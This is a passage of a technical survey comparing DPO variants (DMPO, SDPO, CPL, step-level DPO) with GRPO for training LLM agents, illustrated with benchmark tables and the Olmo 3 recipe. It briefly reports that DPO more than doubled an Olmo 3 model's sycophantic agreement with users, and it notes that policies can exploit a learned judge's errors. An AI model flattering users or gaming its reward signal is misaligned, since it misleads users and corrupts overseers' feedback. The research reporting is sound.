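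The paper acknowledges that the optimal occupancy may be unattainable, because each new state depends on the previous state, the action and the environment's reply. In the earlier two-token example, with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the formula for $d^*$ puts 22% of the occupancy on first tokens and 78% on second tokens, where the rewards are. No policy can produce this split, because every response has one first token and one second token. Nika and colleagues add the constraint that a policy must be able to produce the occupancy, which is why a value term for each state reappears in their version. The DMPO paper describes its loss as a good approximation.

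In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object that DMPO applies the discount twice, once in the occupancy and once when adding up rewards. This seems mistaken, since the discount inside the occupancy cancels in the ratio $d^\pi/d_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their stronger objection is that DMPO divides by length to remove $Z$ without a reason to think that preferences work that way.

### DMPO against DPO

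A loss can still be useful when its derivation is weak. The DMPO experiments used the same three environments, with expert episodes as winners. In the noisy setting, the losers were failed attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words. The table shows average rewards over three training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
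|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but several gaps are no larger than the reported variation between runs. The largest difference in the table favours DPO, on familiar ALFWorld tasks with Llama. DMPO also has an extra setting to tune, $\gamma$, and its developers tried ten values of it as well as nine of $\beta$.

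In the clean setting, which leaves out the garbled attempts, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and ETO scored 0.698. On ScienceWorld, DMPO scored 0.724 to ETO's 0.685 on familiar tasks and 0.617 to 0.611 on new ones. The DMPO team produced these ETO scores in its own runs. Song and colleagues had reported 0.738 and 0.650 for ETO on the same ScienceWorld tests, both higher than DMPO's results.

DPO and DMPO differed most clearly in how the length of the losing episodes affected them. The team sorted the noisy losing episodes into three groups by length, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained Mistral-7B on each group. As the losing episodes grew longer, DPO's performance on ScienceWorld fell quickly, while DMPO's remained fairly steady.

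Unequal credit can explain this without a leftover partition function. Suppose a losing episode ends in 30 meaningless actions and $\beta = 0.1$. If training lowers each action's log-probability by 1, the gap widens by 3, and the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Learning from that pair nearly stops, even if the model has learned nothing about the step that mattered. DMPO gives late actions less weight, so meaningless actions at the end contribute less to the gap. The best $\gamma$ was indeed smaller with noisy data than with clean data, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this weighting from that of dividing by length.

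### Comparing segments that start from the same history

Ma and colleagues work on agents that negotiate, cooperate or compete in conversation. They make two objections to comparing whole conversations. The first is the credit problem, in which harmless turns in the losing conversation count as bad. The second is that a conversation may score higher by luck, because the other speaker behaved differently.

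Their method, segment-level DPO (SDPO), starts from a conversation in which the agent scored below 7 out of 10 for reaching its goal. GPT-4o picks the turn where the agent went wrong. The agent then continues the conversation from just before that turn five times, and the best continuation becomes the winner if it scores higher than the original. Finally, GPT-4o selects the part of the winner that it considers responsible for the improvement, and the method takes an equally long part of the loser. If the segments start at turn $e$ and contain $m$ turns, the score is

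$$S = \beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+m-1}\delta_t.$$

Resampling from a shared history makes everything before the mistake cancel exactly. The token-level derivation requires both sides to run to the end of the conversation, so dropping the later turns is exact only if their log-ratios would add up to the same total on both sides.

Ma and colleagues derive their loss differently, from DMPO's occupancy measure, and use segments of equal length to remove $Z$. But the occupancy of a turn includes the probabilities of the turns before it, so their equations would give the turns of a three-turn segment weights of 3, 2 and 1, rather than the equal weights in the SDPO loss.

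SDPO was tested on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations. GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship fared, from -5 to 5. All the methods below started from the same Llama-3.1-8B agent, trained to imitate GPT-4-turbo. The DPO baseline compared only the first differing turn of each SDPO pair. The last column averages the goal and relationship scores across three conversation partners.

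| Training | Goal, against a copy of itself | Goal, against GPT-4o | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 |
| DPO on single turns | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 |

ETO and DMPO are again nearly tied, and SDPO has a modest lead that also appeared with a Mistral model. The results come from a single test run. GPT-4o both chose the segments and scored the conversations, so part of the lead may reflect a match with GPT-4o's preferences. Three authors checked 40 pairs by hand and on average judged GPT-4o's choice of the faulty turn correct in 27.3 cases, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0.

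Training worked better when the winner's and loser's segments were the same length. When the agent talked to a copy of itself, it reached a goal score of 8.40 with fixed segments of three turns each and 8.34 with five. The score fell to 7.77 when the winner's segment had three turns and the loser's had one. When the loser's segment was longer (three turns to the winner's one, or five to the winner's three), training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation.

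Ma and colleagues take these failures as evidence that $Z$ must cancel. The collapses could also have occurred because a longer losing segment gives DPO more log-probabilities to lower than to raise. But the whole-episode methods trained on pairs of unequal length too, and they did not collapse.

### Comparing segments by regret

Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning (CPL) can learn from preferences between stretches that start at different points and stop before the episode ends. In the jacket task, two ten-step stretches that both stop before the purchase earn no reward. A model based on summed reward therefore predicts that people will choose between them at random, even if the agent found the right product in one and strayed from the task in the other.

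CPL instead uses the regret preference model, in which people compare actions by their advantages. With an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$ and no reference policy, the advantage of an action is exactly $\beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. The score of a segment is therefore

$$S = \beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

CPL assumes that people judge segments by their advantages, so no unknown values have to cancel, even when segments start in different states or the environment involves chance. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from people who judge this way. DPO is the special case in which segments last one step and start from the same state, with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus.

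The assumption is demanding because the labeller has to recognise a good move before its benefits appear. Using CPL also requires knowing how strongly people discount later steps. When segments differ in length, the version without a reference policy can score the longer one lower even if neither contains a mistake. At $\beta = 1$ without discounting, ten choices among ten equally good actions score -23, and twenty such choices score -46. The DMPO paper describes CPL as limited to pairs of equal length. Using log-ratios to a reference policy would remove this particular length bias, since a choice scores zero when the policy makes it as often as the reference does.

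Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using segments of 64 steps. They labelled the preferences using an expert agent's estimated advantages, so the preferences followed the regret model by construction. CPL beat a method that learns a reward model and then applies offline reinforcement learning in five of the six tasks when each segment appeared in only one comparison and the robot's state was given as numbers. With camera images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks. CPL's network had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for the other method, and training took 10.2 hours instead of 16.5.

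CPL had mixed results with real human preferences, which came from 100 or 500 comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset, it scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the reward-model method, but on one walking dataset it scored 48.3 against 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels did not follow the regret model, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

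For these small datasets they used a method from An and colleagues (2023), who had already trained control policies from preferences without a reward model. They first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. The network is a separate model of human preferences, though not a reward model in the usual sense, because it can't score a single action.

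Another technique from An and colleagues helps choose among the many policies that fit a finite dataset equally well. It multiplies the losing segment's score by a number between 0 and 1. Raising the probabilities of both segments then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close to the actions in the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL and its regret model.

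### Comparing single steps from a shared history

If two actions follow exactly the same history, their comparison is a one-step problem again. Step-level DPO uses the score $S = \beta\,\delta_t$ for one action on each side. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\delta_w^* - \beta\delta_l^* = Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a_l),$$

because both actions share $V^*(s)$. The label bears on only two actions, and the formula survives random transitions because $Q^*$ already averages over them.

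The difficulty shifts to labelling, because the label has to follow $Q^*$ and so reflect everything that could come later. A person can do this easily when comparing "select size M" with "select size L". Two search queries are harder to compare, since both look reasonable and their effects appear many steps later.

One can instead run the agent onward from each action and compare the final rewards, but a single continuation from each is unreliable. If one action leads to success 66% of the time and another 63%, one continuation of each ranks them in the wrong order in 47% of the cases where the results differ. Estimating a success rate near 50% with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 continuations. Comparing two actions at each of twenty steps would therefore take about 4,000 continuations for one episode.

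Continuations from the current policy also measure the wrong quantity, because $Q^*$ assumes the best policy is followed from then on. In the two-token example, the two first tokens would look equally good when judged by continuations from the reference policy, although A is better.

Song and colleagues tried a step-level version of ETO on WebShop. The agent followed the expert's path up to some step and then chose its own action, which they judged by the final reward. This version scored 8.3 with the same settings that gave whole-episode ETO 67.4. Lowering the learning rate tenfold and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 brought the score to 62.8, just below the 63.1 from imitation alone. Mixing step-level and whole-episode pairs gave 64.3. They suspect that final rewards were too inaccurate an estimate of the quality of single actions.

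SOTOPIA's single-turn DPO baseline improved on imitation, but by less than the methods that compared several turns. GPT-4o had already identified the faulty turn for this baseline, so locating the mistake was not enough to match those methods. A better conversation may require several coordinated turns, and single-turn training changes only the first of them.

### Agent studies from 2026

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* combines whole-episode and step-level losses. The agent attempts each question four times, and the method pairs the best attempt with the worst, judged mainly by whether GPT-4o accepts the final answer. It then matches steps between the two attempts if the steps use similar actions, tools and stored information, and applies the DPO loss to each matched pair of steps. The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web search and other tools,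 and on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

| Training | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole episodes | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| With matched steps added | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| With extra weight on difficult pairs | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 33.1% | 40.0% |

Matching steps gives a large gain, but the derivation doesn't justify it because it assumes a shared history, and matched steps start from states that are only similar. Similar states can have different values, and that difference stays in the comparison. The labels also come from the final answers, so a sensible search in a failed attempt still counts as worse than the matching search in a successful one. Matching similar decisions may help by focusing the comparison on how they differ, but the experiment doesn't test this.

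In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) study phone agents that should follow a user's attitude to privacy. A cautious user wants extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out, so the preferred and rejected episodes often differ in length. They lined up the two episodes position by position, filled the gaps with a placeholder for "no action", and applied a DPO loss at each position.

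They then switched off the loss wherever the preferred side has only a placeholder, and multiplied the gap at each step by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly the two actions differ on privacy. The compliance score measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches the requested attitude.

| Training | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.86 |
| DPO | 31.94 |
| DPO, placeholders switched off | 35.52 |
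| DPO, steps weighted by privacy relevance | 38.93 |
| Both changes | 46.22 |

All five versions chose the correct action at about 65% of steps, so the gain was in following the preference rather than general competence. Plain DPO was weak partly because of the placeholders, which would have been unnecessary with a score summed over each episode. Adding the weights helped more than removing the placeholders. The weights came from hand-written rules that score actions by their effect on privacy, with a language model helping to recognise equivalent actions. Those rules act as a reward for individual steps, so much of the improvement came from information that the episode-level preferences did not contain.

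## Where is DPO used today, and what is used for longer tasks?

In openly documented recipes from 2025 and 2026, DPO usually comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, and it mostly improves single responses. Two projects from autumn 2026 that train agents to act over many steps go straight from imitation to reinforcement learning. DPO saves effort by learning from episodes collected beforehand, but these episodes become less useful for training as tasks get longer.

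### DPO in the Olmo 3 recipe

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each training stage for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is trained first to imitate about 2.3 million examples, then with DPO on 200,000 preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

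The team took the preferred response in each of these pairs from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model. They assumed, without comparing the two, that the larger model's answer was better. This approach, called delta learning, relies more on the contrast between the responses than on the quality of the preferred one. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, training it further to imitate the preferred responses lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team suspects that imitation hurt because the preferred responses were worse than the examples the model had already learned from, but that the contrast within the pairs still pointed towards better reasoning.

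The larger model's response is always the preferred one, so the DPO loss on these pairs has no minimum. This may be why Ettinger and colleagues found it important to stop training early. They tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. The first release had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and the team later continued the run to 2,300 steps.

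| Benchmark | Imitation | DPO | 750 steps of RL | 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench, following exact instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
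| AlpacaEval 2, general chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO improved reasoning by 4 to 6 points and chat by 9.5, but made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. Reinforcement learning more than reversed that loss, since a program can check whether a response obeys an instruction such as a word limit. By the end, however, the model had lost all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval.

The team also tested the 7-billion-parameter model with one or both of the last two stages left out. The average on the same ten benchmarks was 70.1 after imitation alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. DPO alone did better than reinforcement learning alone on programming and on both maths competitions, though by only 0.3 points on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning did better on following instructions. These scores come from a single run. The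 two methods also used different training data, since DPO learned from a larger model's answers and reinforcement learning from the model's own attempts.

That difference may explain why, after DPO, the model also solved more competition problems when it had several attempts at each. The multi-turn DPO of Xiong and colleagues, which used only the models' own attempts, had mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they were already capable of finding.

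DPO took much less time than reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the extension took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

Alongside *Olmo 3*'s benchmark gains, a 7-billion-parameter version of the model became more likely to agree with users in order to please them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less of this behaviour than training only on pairs that matched a strong model's response with a weak model's.

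### Other recipes

Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the same institute, has the same three stages in the same order. It collected responses from a varied pool of models and used a language model to judge them. According to Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, some of the responses came from the model being trained, which helps DPO adjust the tokens that this model is likely to write.

Lambert's lecture lists several other models trained with DPO. SmolLM3 was trained with it on reasoning traces after imitation, and had no reinforcement learning stage. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalised version on partly fresh data, followed by reinforcement learning. For one stage of Nemotron 3, NVIDIA used DPO, combined with a second preference loss, instead of reinforcement learning, but a generative reward model (one that writes out its judgement) still scored the data first.

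The last of Qwen3's four stages is reinforcement learning for general abilities, including instruction following and tool use. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that performance on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench fell over the last two stages, which the team accepted in exchange for versatility. The team planned to use more compute for reinforcement learning with agents that learn from their environment.

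Lambert thinks that DPO suits recipes that draw on many teacher models, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. He says DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He offers this as a hypothesis, and his examples are all open models. Closed developers rarely publish stage-by-stage recipes, so outsiders can't tell how much they use DPO.

### Why fixed pairs cover less of a longer task

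In a longer task, unlike a one-step task, the agent's actions determine what it sees next. Suppose every recorded attempt to buy the waterproof jacket starts with a search for "waterproof jacket", and training makes the agent start with a brand name instead. It then sees product lists that appear in no preference pair. DPO computes its loss only on the recorded episodes, so the loss doesn't reflect what the agent does with these lists.

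Suppose the agent has a 2% chance at each step of leaving the states that the data covers, and never returns to them. The share of fifty-step episodes that stay covered throughout is

$$0.98^{50} = 0.36.$$

In a 50-step episode, the agent makes an average of about 18 decisions in states that the data doesn't cover. In a ten-step episode, it makes 0.85. An episode five times as long has about 21 times as many of these decisions because leaving the covered states early affects every later step. The real effect may be worse, since an agent in an unfamiliar state is more likely to make further mistakes.

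The ability to recover makes a large difference. If the agent had a 20% chance at each step of getting back to familiar states, only about 9% of its decisions in a very long episode would fall outside the data. This makes it valuable to record episodes in which an agent goes wrong and corrects itself, which an expert who never goes wrong doesn't provide.

Small changes to the policy also compound over an episode, so a policy that looks close to its reference at every step can still produce a very different mix of episodes. If training makes each of fifty actions 5% more likely, the whole sequence becomes $1.05^{50}$, or about 11.5, times as likely.

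Collecting fresh comparisons solves the coverage problem but does not make long episodes easy to learn from. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) analyses a method that keeps collecting comparisons and updating a reward model. When the reward is linear in a fixed set of features of the whole response, the paper's bound on the number of comparisons does not depend on length. When every token has its own reward, the bound grows with the cube of the length, partly because longer responses can earn more total reward. If the error is measured as a share of the largest possible total, making responses ten times longer raises the bound about tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

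### Collecting new episodes and repeating DPO

A partial remedy is to let the newly trained agent attempt the tasks, build preference pairs from its attempts and apply DPO again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for single responses, in which a reward model picks the best and worst of several new responses as the winner and loser. If a program can check an agent's results, it can replace the reward model.

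If the agent now searches by brand, the new pairs contain the product lists those searches return. But each update changes the agent again, so the training data always comes from an earlier version. Shorter rounds narrow this gap but require more frequent sampling.

Additional training rounds can reduce quality. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds on dialogue with Llama 3.2-3B. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model to label the new pairs and deliberately reversed 10% of the labels. Quality peaked in the second round and fell in the third. Each round used the previous policy as its reference, so errors learned in one round carried over to the next. ETO, which trains on expert and failed episodes, also performed worse after one or two rounds.

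Fu and Xue's solution is to average the weights of earlier policies and use the result as the reference. When this average collapsed onto a single earlier policy, the final model's responses won 63.0% of comparisons with those of the supervised model. When the average drew on several policies, they won 68.4%. The test covers dialogue with a small model, so it doesn't show whether the approach would steady a long-running agent.

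Repeated DPO can also require a lot of sampling. In each round of their maths experiments, Xiong and colleagues collected 30 attempts at each of 20,000 problems, or 600,000 attempts. Even a single round can require many attempts. *OffSeeker* used DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning for research agents, and trained on about 21,000 pairs. Each task supplied two good and two bad attempts, which made four pairs, so the project needed at least about 21,000 attempts.

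By comparison, *Glasseek* (2026) used 12,800 attempts to train a search agent based on Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning (100 updates, each with 16 prompts and eight attempts per prompt). That run took about 1,536 GPU-hours, against 240 for the imitation stage before it. These projects had different tasks and episode lengths, so their counts don't show which method needs fewer attempts. DPO's practical advantage is that developers can collect all the attempts in advance, in parallel, and reuse them when they change a setting.

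Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate responses during training. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 run, responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the team estimates that generating them used about five times as much computation as updating the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generation used about 14 times as much. Generation is usually even slower for an agent that also has to wait for web pages or other programs.

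### Reinforcement learning from checkable results

Like DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids a learned reward model. It can be used when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, and the result of that check serves as the reward. Ettinger and colleagues check maths answers against a reference, run code on test cases, and use small programs to check whether a response meets every constraint in its prompt.

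Many such recipes build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. As *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains, the group's average replaces the value network that PPO would use. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Suppose the shopping agent makes eight attempts, and a program finds that three of the orders contain the right jacket in size M. The average reward is 0.375, so each success has an advantage of 0.625 and each failure one of -0.375. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Like whole-episode DPO, GRPO doesn't identify which step made an attempt succeed or fail.

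If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem for long tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes a fifty-step task only 0.5% of the time, so only 4% of its groups of eight would contain a success. For this reason, training usually starts with imitation. For example, *TRACE* (2026), which trains an agent to find root causes with tools, starts with 1,200 successful episodes from a teacher model and then samples eight attempts per prompt for GRPO. To filter out problems that were too easy, Ettinger and colleagues removed those that the 7-billion-parameter model already solved in more than 62.5% of its attempts. They also discarded groups with identical rewards and sampled replacements.

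They also dropped the KL penalty from the objective, and report that this allowed larger changes to the policy without over-optimisation or instability. Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when the reward comes from a test than when it comes from an estimate that is reliable only near its training data. Without the penalty, the reinforcement learning stage no longer optimises the KL-penalised objective from which DPO is derived.

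### How GRPO and DPO use the same attempts

With rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO can be written in terms of pairs. Let $W$ be the successful attempts in a group, $L$ the failed ones, and $g_i$ the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions in attempt $i$. Without PPO-style limits on the size of the update, GRPO moves the policy in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,g_i = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i\in W}\sum_{j\in L}\big(g_i-g_j\big).$$

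In the jacket example, the three successes and five failures make 15 pairs, all with the same weight. DPO would also separate the success from the failure in each pair, but it would give the pair less weight as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* proves a result of this kind for its own version of GRPO, and concludes that DPO keeps the same direction of improvement while avoiding repeated sampling. That conclusion goes too far, because sums of the same pairwise terms can point in different directions if the weights differ. The sum also estimates how to raise the success rate only if the pairs come from the current policy, and DPO's pairs normally come from an older one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) more cautiously describes a tradeoff in which DPO works with responses from any source but does not guarantee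 that a lower loss means a higher expected reward.

Fresh attempts also help when the environment involves chance, because failures appear at their true rate. However, the original version of GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ettinger and colleagues leave out this division because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. The division can also distort decisions about risk.

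Suppose an agent chooses between the earlier gamble, which returned 2 with probability 0.9 and -10 with probability 0.1, and a safe action that always returns 1. If the agent gambles half the time and GRPO uses groups of eight, subtracting only the mean gives an average update that correctly moves away from gambling. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the average update moves towards gambling. About 66% of groups contain no failed gamble, so gambling looks better in them. In the other groups, the failure makes the standard deviation much larger, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for the failure.

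### Where model judges return

A program checks only what somebody thought to test. It can confirm that the order contains the right jacket, but it can't easily determine whether the agent explained a delay tactfully or asked the customer too many questions. For such qualities, developers still need people's preferences, a learned reward model or a language model as a judge. GRPO can use the score from any of these in place of a test result.

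General chat made up about a fifth of the prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. Qwen3 32B acted as the judge for these prompts, giving each response a reward from 0 to 1, sometimes after comparing it with a reference answer. The larger Olmo 3 model's AlpacaEval score still fell during this stage. The results don't show whether the judge, the mixture of tasks or something else caused the fall.

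*Autodata* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on legal questions with GRPO, using 2,800 prompts with eight attempts each. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answers against written criteria. On 500 test questions, the trained model scored 0.393 with the same judge and 0.441 with GPT-5 as an independent judge. Qwen3.5-397B, which is about a hundred times larger and did not have this training, scored 0.358 and 0.404. The small model also scored higher than the large one under GPT-5, so it is less likely to have merely learned Kimi-K2.6's preferences, although the two judges could share some.

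When the judge is learned, the policy can again exploit its errors. One defence, used in Jia's method, is to be pessimistic about the reward. Among the reward models that fit the collected comparisons reasonably well, the method picks the one under which the new policy improves least on the previous policy, and trains the new policy to do well even under that model. New comparisons then narrow the range of plausible reward models.

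### Comparisons on multi-step tasks

The few direct comparisons between DPO and online reinforcement learning on agent tasks disagree. ETO, which uses DPO with expert episodes as winners, earned higher rewards than PPO in all three of its simulated environments. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, where the winners were the agent's own best attempts, Flow-GRPO beat whole-episode DPO by 10 points on AIME 2024 and about 12 on GAIA. DPO overtook Flow-GRPO only after the team added comparisons between matched steps.

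The two comparisons use different reinforcement learning algorithms and different sources of winning episodes, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss. But they suggest that DPO does better on long tasks when someone supplies good episodes, or comparisons that are more precise than a final result can give. The table combines this evidence with the results on shorter tasks.

| Steps | Chance in the environment | Checkable result | Cost of sampling | Suitable method | Evidence |
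|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | None | No | High | DPO on fixed pairs | DPO beat PPO in 2023, but PPO did better in most later tests |
| One response | None | No | Affordable | Reward model and PPO, or repeated DPO | PPO scored highest on HH-RLHF, and repeated DPO came second |
| One long response | None | Yes | Affordable | DPO, then GRPO | The 7B model of Ettinger and colleagues averaged 72.7 with DPO and 74.1 with both |
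| A few turns | Almost none | Yes | Low | Repeated DPO on whole episodes, with the environment's text masked | M-DPO beat imitation on four models, with no test against PPO |
| Many | Little | Yes | High | Imitation, then DPO with expert episodes as winners | ETO beat imitation in three simulated environments |
| Many | Some | Yes | Affordable | Imitation, then GRPO | Flow-GRPO beat whole-episode DPO on GAIA, and *TRACE* uses this order |
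| Many | Rare but severe losses | Yes, with graded scores | Low, in a simulator | Reinforcement learning on average returns | The gamble calculation, with no controlled experiment |
| Any number | Any | No | Affordable | GRPO with a model judge or learned reward model | *Autodata* improved legal answers, as scored by two model judges |
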